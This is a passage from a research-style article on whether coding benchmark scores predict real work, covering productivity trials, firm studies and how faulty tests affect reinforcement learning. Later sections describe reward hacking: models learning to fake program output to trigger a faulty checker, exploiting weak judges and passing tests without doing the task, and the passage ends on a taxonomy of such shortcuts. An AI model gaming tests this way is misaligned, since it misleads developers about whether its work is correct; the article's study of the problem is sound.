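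This support is limited because all these tasks involve writing a patch that is graded with tests, mostly in the same kind of open-source project. The models also range from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, and almost any coding test would rank those two correctly. Customers usually have to choose among the leading models, whose scores are close.

A benchmark score also predicts job performance less reliably when the job requires an activity the benchmark leaves out. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest score of the seven models in RealSWE, which tests issue fixing, with both the original and the realistic requests. But in SWE-CoWork, it sent its colleagues an average of zero messages and learned only about 2 percent of the requirements they held.

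According to Berndt and colleagues, a broad reading of the scores would need evidence of factor structure (whether results on different activities rise and fall together closely enough to suggest a common ability), stable scores, and predictive validity, such as a link to results at work. Researchers could look for a common ability by giving 20 current models the same harness and scoring them on fixing issues, reviewing patches, clarifying requirements and maintaining one codebase over many changes. They could then test whether a new model's pass rate on fixing issues predicts its results on the other three activities better than a simple guess based on its release date.

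## Do higher scores go with better results at work?

Researchers can test whether pass rates track professional ability by collecting scores and work results for the same models and calculating a correlation coefficient, *r*. They convert each value to its distance from the average in standard deviations, counting distances below the average as negative, then multiply the two distances for each model and average the products. The result is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and about 0 if they show no linear trend.

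A high correlation does not mean that the two measures rise at the same rate or rank models in the same order. The three invented models had pass rates of 50, 65 and 80 percent. If maintainers would merge 30, 33 and 36 percent of their patches, *r* is exactly 1, although the merge rate rises by 6 points while the pass rate rises by 30. If they would merge 30, 38 and 36 percent, *r* is still 0.72, although the model with the second-highest pass rate has the highest merge rate.

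### Across models, across tasks and over time

The claim that scores correlate with real work can mean several things, and each needs different data.

| Correlation | Question | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Across models | Do models with higher pass rates give better results? | A pass rate and a work result for each of many models, on similar work under the same conditions |
| Across tasks | Are patches that pass the tests better than patches that fail? | Independent judgements of both passing and failing patches |
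| Over time | Do results at work improve as scores rise? | Repeated measurements of the same kind of work with successive generations of models |

Test results and reviewers' verdicts may agree well across tasks because a model produces good patches on easy tasks and bad ones on hard tasks. That agreement would not help a customer choose between two models. A correlation over time is even easier to misread, since any two things that both grow will correlate. For example, pass rates and AI companies' electricity bills have probably both risen. A more informative check is whether unusually large jumps in the score come with unusually large improvements at work.

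METR's study of whether maintainers would merge AI-written patches can't fully test whether passing the tests correlates with being merged across tasks. The maintainers reviewed only 31 of the roughly 200 patches that failed the tests, and METR assumed that they would reject the rest. That is a reasonable way to estimate a merge rate, but measuring a correlation also requires knowing how often maintainers would merge patches that failed.

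The correlation between passing the tests and being accepted by maintainers depends heavily on what share of failing patches maintainers would accept. In METR's averages, about 58 percent of patches pass, and maintainers accept about 39 percent of those. The correlation is 0.46 if they would accept none of the failing patches, and 0.40 if they would accept 4 percent, which is close to what METR found in a small check. At 19 percent, which such a small check can't rule out, it falls to 0.21. A proper estimate would need reviews of a large random sample of failing patches by people who don't know the test results, whereas METR told its maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader.

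The study also provides little evidence about the correlation across models. Its five models passed the tests on 30, 51, 60, 61 and 63 tasks, so the top three scores are nearly equal. Part of the correlation also follows from the assumption that patches that fail the tests wouldn't be merged, because under that assumption a model that passes on 30 tasks can't have more than 30 patches merged.

### How noise and selection hide a correlation

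Chance errors make a correlation look weaker than it is. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between models. The rest is luck, such as a favourable set of tasks or an unusually strict reviewer. If the errors in the two measures are independent,

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the work result)

If the true *r* is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.7 for the benchmark and 0.6 for the reviewers' verdicts, the observed *r* is 0.8 × √0.42, or about 0.52. A researcher who found 0.52 might call the benchmark a mediocre guide, though much of the weakness comes from measurement error. Averaging the verdicts of three equally good panels of reviewers would raise the reliability of the verdicts from 0.6 to about 0.82 and the observed *r* to 0.61. Averaging does not remove errors that recur in every measurement,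 such as those caused by contamination.

Comparing only the best models weakens the correlation further. Suppose the leading models have a fraction *u* of the spread in scores found among all models, and the relationship is otherwise the same. Then

*r* among leading models = *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

If *r* is 0.8 across all models and the leading models have a third of the spread, *r* among the leading models is 0.41. With the same reliabilities as before, a researcher would observe about 0.26.

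In practice the reliabilities would fall too, because the real differences shrink while the chance errors stay the same size. A score on SWE-bench Pro has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the reliability is 12² / (12² + 1.8²), or 0.98. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the reliability is 0.55.

A study needs about 27 models to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.52 from zero at the usual 5 percent significance level. For a correlation of 0.26, it needs about 114. There are never that many leading models at one time, so finding no correlation among the best five is very weak evidence that there is none.

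A well-known claim about human programmers shows how selection and small samples can mislead. In the mid-2000s, a team at Google built a machine-learning model to find out what predicted good performance in employees. According to *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017), taking part in programming contests got a negative score. Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, mentioned the result in a talk and suggested that contest winners are used to finding a quick solution and moving on. It is tempting to apply his remark to AI because programming contests resemble coding benchmarks.

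Several bloggers objected that Google's employees are not a random sample. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) points out that the claim can't be true of the general population, since most people can't program at all. *Berkson's paradox* (2015) explains how selection alone could produce the result. Suppose a university rates applicants on contests and on job performance, each from 0 to 100, and admits those whose ratings total at least 150. If the two ratings are independent and evenly spread, their correlation is zero among applicants but −0.5 among those admitted. An applicant with a contest rating of 60 needs a job rating of at least 90 to get in, while one with a perfect contest rating needs only 50.

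Norvig later gave a simpler explanation, that the correlation had been real in a small initial data set but went away when Google gathered more data. If an analyst checks many rare events, a few will seem to predict performance by chance, and it is easy to make up a story that explains them. The larger data set does not prove that contests are useless as a guide, because Google had still hired only people who did well by its other standards.

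Selection could distort comparisons of coding models in the same way. Suppose a company tries a model only if it has a high benchmark score or a strong recommendation from engineers. The low-scoring models it tries will then have unusually strong recommendations, so higher scores may appear to go with worse work.

### Benchmark gains and time saved

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared how much seven language models helped programmers. The models are obsolete, but the experiment directly tested whether models with higher benchmark scores helped more, which later productivity studies have rarely done. The 243 participants, 80 percent of them computer science students, had 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could. Each worked either without AI or with one model, which offered autocomplete suggestions or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers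 assigned people to groups at random, except for the GPT-4o group, which they added later.

People without AI averaged 400 seconds per task. The table lists the models from lowest to highest score on existing benchmarks and combines the autocomplete and chat versions.

| Model | Change in average time per task |
|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds shorter |
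| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter |
| GPT-4o | 60 seconds shorter |

The weakest model on the benchmarks was also the least useful, but the order of the other three is uncertain. Only the result for GPT-3.5 was statistically significant. The rank correlation between benchmark order and time saved is 0.4 for all four models and 1 without GPT-4o, so a single group can change the conclusion. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

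Mozannar and colleagues also compared gains in benchmark scores with gains in programmers' speed. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19 percent higher on HumanEval than that of CodeLlama-7b, and its users were 22.8 percent faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85 percent higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3 percent faster. The researchers suggest that beyond a certain point, benchmark gains may bring little practical benefit. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the speed gains are wide, from 2.8 to 38.7 percent for the first and from −11.2 to 24.6 percent for the second, so the two speed gains could be equal. Even then, they would not be proportional to the benchmark gains, because the second benchmark gain was more than four times as large as the first.

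Developers' preferences were a poor guide to how much time a model saved. People accepted 5 percent of CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete suggestions and 9 percent of CodeLlama-7b's, although the larger model saved more time. Users of the larger model often complained that its suggestions ignored the context. A leaderboard based on accepted suggestions could therefore rank models by how pleasant they are to use instead of how much work they save.

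The benefit also depended on the type of task. With AI, people spent 26.3 percent less time on data manipulation and 17.1 percent less on editing code, but 11.4 percent more on algorithmic problems. These problems came from HumanEval, the benchmark the researchers used to compare the models. The result is only suggestive, but AI may not save the most time on work that resembles the benchmark.

In *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?*, Reiter (2025) compares SWE-bench with a study by Pandey and colleagues, in which 26 engineers logged their time on real projects with GitHub Copilot. Copilot saved them about a third of their time on the tasks they used it for. The savings were largest on documentation and smallest on debugging and refactoring, while SWE-bench consists largely of bug fixes. Reiter suspects that the average saving is too high, because people may work differently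 when they know they are in a study.

In January 2025, Reiter knew of no data on whether models that do well on SWE-bench also do well in studies of this kind. Much of the evidence since then compares work done with AI to work done without it. Such comparisons can show whether the tools of a given period were useful, but not whether a higher-scoring model was more useful than a lower-scoring one.

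### METR's productivity trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent.

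The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and after the study they still believed it had done so by 20 percent. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39 percent and machine-learning experts 38 percent, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Developers' own estimates of how much time a model saves them are therefore weak evidence that its benchmark score predicts real benefits.

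Leading models at the time resolved 40 to 52 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, as METR notes in its later study of merge decisions. METR says the gap between test results and reviewers' verdicts makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. The developers also knew their projects well, so a model sped them up only if it saved more time than they spent explaining the task and checking the answer. The trial did not compare models, so it does not show whether a low-scoring model would have done better or worse.

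METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reports these changes in the time that tasks took with AI:

| Developers | Change in time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
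| 10 returning, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable evidence of the true effect. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred others. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided issues that might take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore probably missed many of the developers and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimates understate the benefit.

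Other problems could bias the estimates in either direction. Some developers worked on another task while an agent was running, so they could not say exactly how long the first task took. Some said the quality of their finished work, including how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. Developers also left more tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks they had to do without it.

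TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to gauge the effect of the missing tasks. TFD estimates that AI made tasks 6 percent faster across the whole sample, 12 percent faster when developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 25 percent faster for the developer who gained most. If half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing and resembled those that gained most, the overall gain would be about 20 percent. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large gain, and the calculation can't recover data that METR never collected, but it suggests that selection could hide a benefit several times as large as the measured one.

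The change between METR's two trials fits the idea that developers benefit more as models improve. METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. But there are only two trials, and the tools, pay and mix of developers changed along with the models, so a rise in pass rates is one of several possible explanations.

METR is considering experiments in which developers all receive the same fixed tasks, with or without AI. This would stop developers from holding back the tasks on which AI helps most. A version with several models would come much closer to testing whether models with higher pass rates produce better results at work. Researchers could assign each developer a model at random, then compare the time taken and the quality of the finished work with the models' pass rates.

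### More code, but few more releases

Company records cover far more people than METR's trials, and they also cover what happens after someone writes the code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared changes at companies that adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at companies that adopted them later or not at all.

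AI assistants, which answer questions in a chat window or suggest code as engineers type, raised the number of pull requests by 5 percent, which was not statistically significant. Agents raised it by 23 percent and the number of lines of code by 30 percent. Neither significantly increased the number of tasks or projects that companies finished, and the data rule out a gain of more than 12 percent from agents. Chen and Stratton attribute the difference between code produced and work finished to code review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. One would expect this if many patches pass their tests but fall short of what reviewers want.

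A study of 100,000 developers by three economists at MIT and Wharton also found that releases increased much less than the amount of code written. Huxiu's *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026) reports that developers with autocomplete wrote 228 percent more lines of code but made only 10 percent more releases. Those who also used agents that work alongside them wrote 741 percent more lines, opened 65 percent more pull requests and made 20 percent more releases. The increases in code are much larger than in Chen and Stratton's study, probably because theirs counts everyone at a company that adopted the tools, including people who hardly use them.

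Better generations of tools do go with more releases in these figures, so the direction is right. The gain is small because people still do much of the reviewing, integration and distribution. The economists estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and this human work, which means that more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of the other. In a standard model of production with that elasticity and equal weights,

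releases = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

with each quantity measured relative to its starting level. Doubling the code raises releases by 21 percent. Even an unlimited supply of code raises them by only 26 percent unless people do more of the other work or AI takes it over. The equal weights are only for illustration, but they show why a benchmark could measure coding perfectly and still greatly overstate the gain in finished software.

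Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI research and development had not accelerated significantly end to end, although AI developers have the strongest models and use them to build the next ones. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The laboratory's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

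A month later the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The article also links it to faster releases. His remark and the safety report may both be right. A laboratory can release models more often without improving them faster, and if research is getting harder, even steady progress may depend on AI. A single company's trend can't show whether AI is speeding up progress, because nobody knows how fast the laboratory would have progressed without it.

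The choice of outcome matters here too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of coding agents in the company's own research, tracks lines of code, experiments and a capability index separately. The index is closer to the purpose of the research than a count of lines. But if the index is based on benchmark scores, a correlation between the two would not show whether the scores predict results at work.

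## How wrong test verdicts affect reinforcement learning

The tests in collections of training tasks come from the same kind of pull requests as those in SWE-bench, so they have the same faults. During training, a wrong verdict rewards a wrong patch or penalises a correct one. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, mainly because they have studied different kinds of error.

### From a pull request to an update

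In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describe building training tasks from merged pull requests, much as SWE-bench does. Each task has a script that runs the tests. The script should fail on the broken code and pass on the fixed code, and an AI agent repairs any script that doesn't. This check shows that at least one patch can earn the reward, but it doesn't show that other correct patches will earn it or that wrong patches won't.

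Training then repeats four steps:

1. The model makes several rollouts at the same task, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. The script tests the patch from each rollout and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model so that the choices made in above-average rollouts become more likely and those made in below-average rollouts become less likely.

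A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It gives each rollout a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the rollout's choices more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and a larger magnitude has a stronger effect.

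Suppose two of the model's eight rollouts are correct. With perfect tests, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The table compares this with two cases in which the tests make one mistake.

| | Perfect tests | One wrong rollout accepted | One correct rollout rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
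| Correct, passes | +1.73 | +1.29 | +2.65 |
| Correct, fails | – | – | −0.38 |
| Wrong, passes | – | +1.29 | – |
| Wrong, fails | −0.58 | −0.77 | −0.38 |

In the second case, the wrong rollout's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, which is also what each correct rollout gets. The correct rollouts lose a quarter of their advantage. In the third case, the update discourages a correct fix as strongly as the wrong ones. If the tests rejected both correct rollouts, all eight rewards would be 0, so every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the task. It also learns nothing when all eight rollouts pass.

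### Errors that average out and errors that persist

Random errors weaken the training signal by 1 − *a* − *b*, the same factor that shrinks the gap between two models' pass rates, where *a* and *b* are again the tests' rates of false positives and false negatives. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, explain that subtracting the group mean removes the constant that false positives add to the average reward, and leaves only this factor. (Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size a little more.)

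If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2, the signal is at 70 percent of full strength. Training would need about twice as many rollouts (1 / 0.7²) to distinguish the signal from chance variation as reliably.

Real test suites, however, usually give the same wrong verdict each time they check the same program. Suppose a model produces the same wrong program 20 times during training. If verdicts were wrong at random 10 percent of the time, the program would earn the reward about twice and fail about 18 times, so on balance the model would learn to avoid it. If the tests always miss the program's bug, it earns the reward all 20 times. More training then makes the program more common, and once every rollout in the group passes, the model gets no training signal toward a correct fix.

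When tests persistently reject certain correct solutions (false negatives), the model can still learn to do the task, as long as another correct solution passes. It can learn to avoid whatever the tests wrongly reject, though it may pick up an odd habit by doing so.

### Experiments with planted errors

Plesner and colleagues studied random errors and concluded in April 2026 that an imperfect verifier is good enough. They trained models of 8 and 9 billion parameters on 374 beginner-level Python problems from MBPP, rewarding each program for the share of three tests it passed. In the main experiment, they inverted every verdict in some groups, with new random draws each time training returned to a problem. When they inverted up to 15 percent of groups, the models' best scores on 90 other problems stayed within 2 points of those from error-free training. The loss became severe only at 40 percent.

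Inverting a whole group reverses all its advantages, so inverting 15 percent of groups leaves a net signal of 70 percent (the 85 percent of updates that point the right way minus the 15 percent that point the opposite way). Errors within a group did more damage. When Plesner and colleagues inverted 10 percent of the verdicts on single programs or single tests, the best scores fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A weak test suite produces errors more like these, because it may accept one wrong program in a group and reject the others. The 15 percent figure is therefore too high as a general estimate of how many wrong verdicts training can tolerate, even when the errors are random.

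They also replaced the real tests with a judge, a language model that predicted whether each test would pass and made errors of its own. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 87.1 percent, close to the 90.1 percent it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4 percent and then fell to 65.2 percent, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. The model may have learned to produce programs that the small judge wrongly accepted, but each judge was used in only one run.

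In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added persistent errors to a checker's verdicts. They trained two models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can always check. Moderate random errors and most persistent false negatives slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

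Persistent false positives were much more harmful. In one experiment the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and in another it accepted any answer containing "python". According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the share of correct answers reached 85.6 percent with an accurate checker and 64.3 percent with the "Certainly" error, but fell to 0.6 percent with the "python" error.

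The difference came from what else the model did when it used each word. It could begin with "Certainly!" and still solve the problem properly, but to use the word "python", it started writing text that looked like a program and making up the program's output. In one example, it gave about −33.05 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern with many three-word phrases. A phrase that was common at the start led to collapse if answers containing it were usually worse than average, and to a plateau if they were usually better.

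A checker's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of the harm it will do. In another experiment, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, and the models stopped improving too early. The researchers then made the checker accept near misses only above the right answer or only below it. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the results were worse, probably because it pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate.

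Using an accurate checker on one step in ten mostly restored progress in the runs that had stalled, but preventing the collapse required an accurate checker on every second step.

These experiments show that collapse is possible, but not how often it happens with real tests. A suite that accepts any program containing a certain word would be unusual. Weak tests more often accept a program that is nearly right, which is closer to the near-miss experiment.

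### A comparison of weak and strong tests

Zhang tested the effect of errors in an existing test suite. Rajan's audit had shown that such suites accept wrong solutions, but not whether this harms models trained on them. Zhang preregistered the hypothesis and criteria for the main comparison before collecting the data.

The main experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 250 MBPP problems, groups of eight rollouts and 400 training steps. Five runs used MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, and the other five used a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Everything else was the same.

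Models trained with the strong tests finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead on 292 problems they had not trained on, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to count a loss of less than 1.5 points as small.

Some wrong programs passed the weak tests and were rewarded. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that 47.6 percent were wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests, such as inputs that the problem did not allow. In about 12 percent of the groups where any program passed the weak tests, every program that passed them failed the extra tests, so these programs received all of the positive advantage.

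The models do not seem to have learned new mistakes from being rewarded for wrong programs. Untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, and the share of rewards that went to wrong programs did not grow during training. The 55 wrong programs in the largest cluster of errors were all different, so the model was not repeating one trick. Zhang also trained two other small models for 800 steps and again found no growth in the share, although the test on one of them could have missed a modest rise.

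Zhang makes no claims about larger models or longer training, and there are good reasons not to extend the result to frontier models. Even with the strong tests, training raised scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 points on a second benchmark. The data cannot rule out a loss of up to about 0.75 points, more than a third of the average gain. A small percentage loss could matter much more in a training run that improves the model a lot.

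The tasks were also short functions, where a wrong solution has few ways to look right. A patch to a repository can fix the reported case and break something that no test covers. Frontier models are better at finding wrong solutions that look right, and they may also deliberately look for shortcuts, which Zhang's small models showed no sign of doing.

Ye, Liu and colleagues found in *Themis* that better tests helped somewhat larger models, with 7 billion parameters. They generated new tests for programming contest problems and trained the models with them. About 4,000 of the original problems had five tests or fewer, and the new suites had at least 16. Models trained with the new tests did 3 to 5 percent better on average across three benchmarks. The new tests also reject programs that are correct but too slow, so part of the gain may come from a stricter standard rather than from fewer wrong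 verdicts.

### Training on real repositories

Two studies from autumn 2026 are closer to how developers train coding agents. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* follows its audit of SWE-Gym with a training experiment. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO on sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. One set contained original tasks, and another contained audited tasks of similar difficulty, after the researchers had repaired or removed tasks whose tests reject correct patches. They also tried a filter that takes little effort, replacing tasks the untrained model never solved, and a version of the audited set with extra tests to catch wrong patches.

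| Training set | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Runs trained on the audited tasks gained 2.4 and 2.7 points more on the two benchmarks than runs trained on the original tasks. With three runs per task set, each difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so neither is conclusive by itself. But when the researchers averaged the two benchmarks, every run on the audited tasks gained more than every run on the original tasks.

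Filtering out the tasks that the model never solves prevents few of the updates that come from faulty tasks. In the original set, 74 percent of the never-solved tasks had tests that reject correct patches, compared with 20 percent of the tasks that the model sometimes solved. But a never-solved task usually gives every rollout a reward of 0, so it wastes computing time without changing the model. The faulty tasks that the model never solved supplied only 0.9 percent of the groups that led to an update, while the faulty tasks that it sometimes solved, which the filter keeps, supplied 19.5 percent.

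One of these tasks comes from pandas, a Python library for data analysis. The task is to add a warning when a program uses a feature that the pandas developers plan to retire, but the issue doesn't give the wording. The hidden test requires the exact sentence from the original patch. In one group of eight rollouts, all eight added a warning, and the two that reproduced the sentence passed. Four others failed only because of the wording. By the formula above, the two got +1.73 and the four got −0.58, so the model learned to reproduce a particular sentence, perhaps one it remembered from earlier training.

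Removing false positives had no detectable effect in this study. About a quarter of the distinct passing patches on the audited tasks were wrong, but the new tests covered only 143 of the 512 tasks and, in a sample, caught about a quarter of the wrong patches. The tests in the two benchmarks also accept some wrong patches, so the benchmarks can't show whether a model has learned to write fewer of them.

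In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a larger change to the tests and found a larger effect. They checked 17,861 tasks from three public collections by having an AI agent write plausible but wrong patches. Such a patch earned the full reward on 5,351 of the tasks (30 percent). They strengthened the tests for most of these and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4,889 of the tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones.

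The model trained with stronger tests scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at every point of comparison. It reached 59.1 percent after 200 steps, while the other model never exceeded 55.5 percent in 350 steps. Every task in this experiment had tests that accepted a plausible wrong patch, which may explain why the benefit was clearer than in the SWE-Gym study. However, most of the comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* use only one run of each kind, so some of the difference could be luck.

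A developer who compared the two runs by their training rewards would have chosen the worse one. By step 250, the model trained with the original tests had passed all eight attempts on 40.9 percent of its tasks, compared with 29.0 percent for the model trained with stronger tests.

### Filtering out unclear and mismatched tasks

The Qwen Team looks for bad tasks before training starts. They give an AI agent the task description, the repository and the tests, and let it read files and run commands. The agent judges whether the instructions are clear enough for someone to do the task, and whether the tests check what the instructions ask for. The team also tried majority voting over several judgements, and showing the agent examples and the reference patch.

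Some faults are obvious to a human reader. The instructions may be only a few words long, or refer to a private discussion the model cannot open. Some tests check something unrelated to the request, or require output that reproduces a typo in the original code.

The team compared the agent's answers with human labels using F1, a score out of 100 that falls when the agent misses cases or flags them wrongly. The agent scored above 90 on whether the instructions were clear, but between 75 and 81 on whether the tests matched the instructions. Judging the match is harder because the agent has to work out from the code what the tests cover. Seeing the reference patch helped, although a judge that knows one solution might also treat its details as requirements.

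The Qwen Team then trained an internal model with and without the filter. *The Verification Horizon* reports that filtering improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing misleading rewards and how much from avoiding rollouts on hopeless tasks. In the SWE-Gym experiment, replacing the never-solved tasks gave no clear gain, which suggests that misleading rewards are an important part of the explanation.

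Liu and colleagues tested a similar filter that also checked whether the reference patch fixed the issue. It kept 7,500 of the 17,861 tasks. A model trained on these did better at all five points of comparison than one trained on 7,500 tasks the filter had rejected. An unfiltered collection would contain many good tasks as well as bad ones, so this experiment probably overstates how much a developer would gain from filtering.

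Filtering also discards tasks that a small correction could fix. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* reports repairing 184 tasks by adding the missing requirement to the instructions. The untrained model then passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts at each task. On one task from Moto, a tool that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing, adding a single sentence raised the number of passes from zero to seven.

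## What models learn when passing tests is the goal

A model rewarded for passing tests may neglect qualities the tests don't measure, such as readability. Reward hacking, in which a model passes the tests without doing the task, is more serious.

### Qualities that earn nothing

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. All eight patches fix the bug and pass the tests, but a maintainer would merge only three of them. GRPO, which compares each rollout with the rest of its group, would assign these advantages:

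| | Reward for passing the tests | Reward for being mergeable |
|---|---|---|
| Three mergeable patches | 0 | +1.29 |
| Five other patches | 0 | −0.77 |

The test reward doesn't teach the model the difference between a clean patch and a messy one, but a reward for mergeable patches would steer it towards the three patches the maintainer likes.

In this example, training only fails to improve code quality. It makes quality worse if a bad habit happens to help patches pass. Suppose that four of the eight rollouts rewrite a whole function and three of those pass, while the other four make small edits and two of those pass. Each pass has an advantage of +0.77 and each failure has −1.29, so the average is +0.26 for the rewrites and −0.26 for the small edits. Training would favour rewriting even though nobody meant to reward it.

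The most direct evidence concerns the size of patches. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, trained two models to repair short programs and rewarded them only for correct results. They counted how many repairs passed, and how many passed without changing more than the reference fix did. (Verilog is a language for designing computer chips.)

| Model | Language | Pass, before and after training | Pass with a minimal change, before and after |
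|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Verilog | 57.4% → 68.4% | 36.7% → 8.5% |
| 3 billion parameters | Verilog | 45.9% → 47.9% | 34.1% → 18.6% |
| 7 billion parameters | Python | 86.3% → 89.8% | 60.7% → 47.4% |
| 3 billion parameters | Python | 53.8% → 80.5% | 33.7% → 34.3% |

The pass rate rose in all four cases. Minimal repairs became rarer in three and stayed about level in the fourth, where their share of passing repairs still fell from 63 to 43 percent.

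In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) found a similar but weaker effect in newer models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Training on tests alone lowered edit precision, roughly the share of changed lines that the fix needed, by 2 to 7 points. The researchers also asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that had no bugs. After training, all three models changed these programs more often but broke fewer of them. The smallest model left 30.6 percent of the programs alone before training and 19.3 percent afterwards.

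Zhan and colleagues conclude that rewarding models for passing tests teaches them to edit more, but their results on new tasks are mixed. The average edit shrank from 15.3 to 13.8 lines in the smallest model and from 13.7 to 11.9 in the middle one. Only the largest model's average grew, from 7.4 to 7.9. Before training, the two smaller models' small edits were slightly more likely to pass than their large ones. By the calculation above, the reward should at first have favoured small edits, which may be why these models did not end up making larger ones.

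Models make large edits partly out of habit. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) describe a function with a one-line bug. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, most of them to check and clean up the input. Both this rewrite and a one-line fix pass all five tests. When the researchers asked leading models to keep as much of the original code as possible, unnecessary changes fell by about a third and the pass rate rose by 2.3 points.

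Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model with two rewards. When the reward was for correctness alone, the model's unnecessary changes amounted to about 19 percent of a function's length, compared with 5 percent when the reward also penalised those changes. This shows that rewarding correctness alone doesn't eliminate unnecessary changes, but it doesn't establish that the reward causes them.

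There is much less evidence about readability and maintainability. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve the quality of generated code and found that only 70 measured any quality besides the one they set out to improve. It also tested 13 current models and found that the more capable ones write more maintainable code. This is evidence against the idea that training models to pass tests steadily makes their code worse, but the developers of those models also use other data and rewards, so it does not isolate the effect of tests. A direct experiment would train a model on real repositories with a reward for passing tests, then have maintainers review patches from before and after training without knowing which were which. None of the three training experiments above did this.

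### Shortcuts to a pass

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, sorts the shortcuts that models take into six kinds:

- taking the answer from material that is not part of the task
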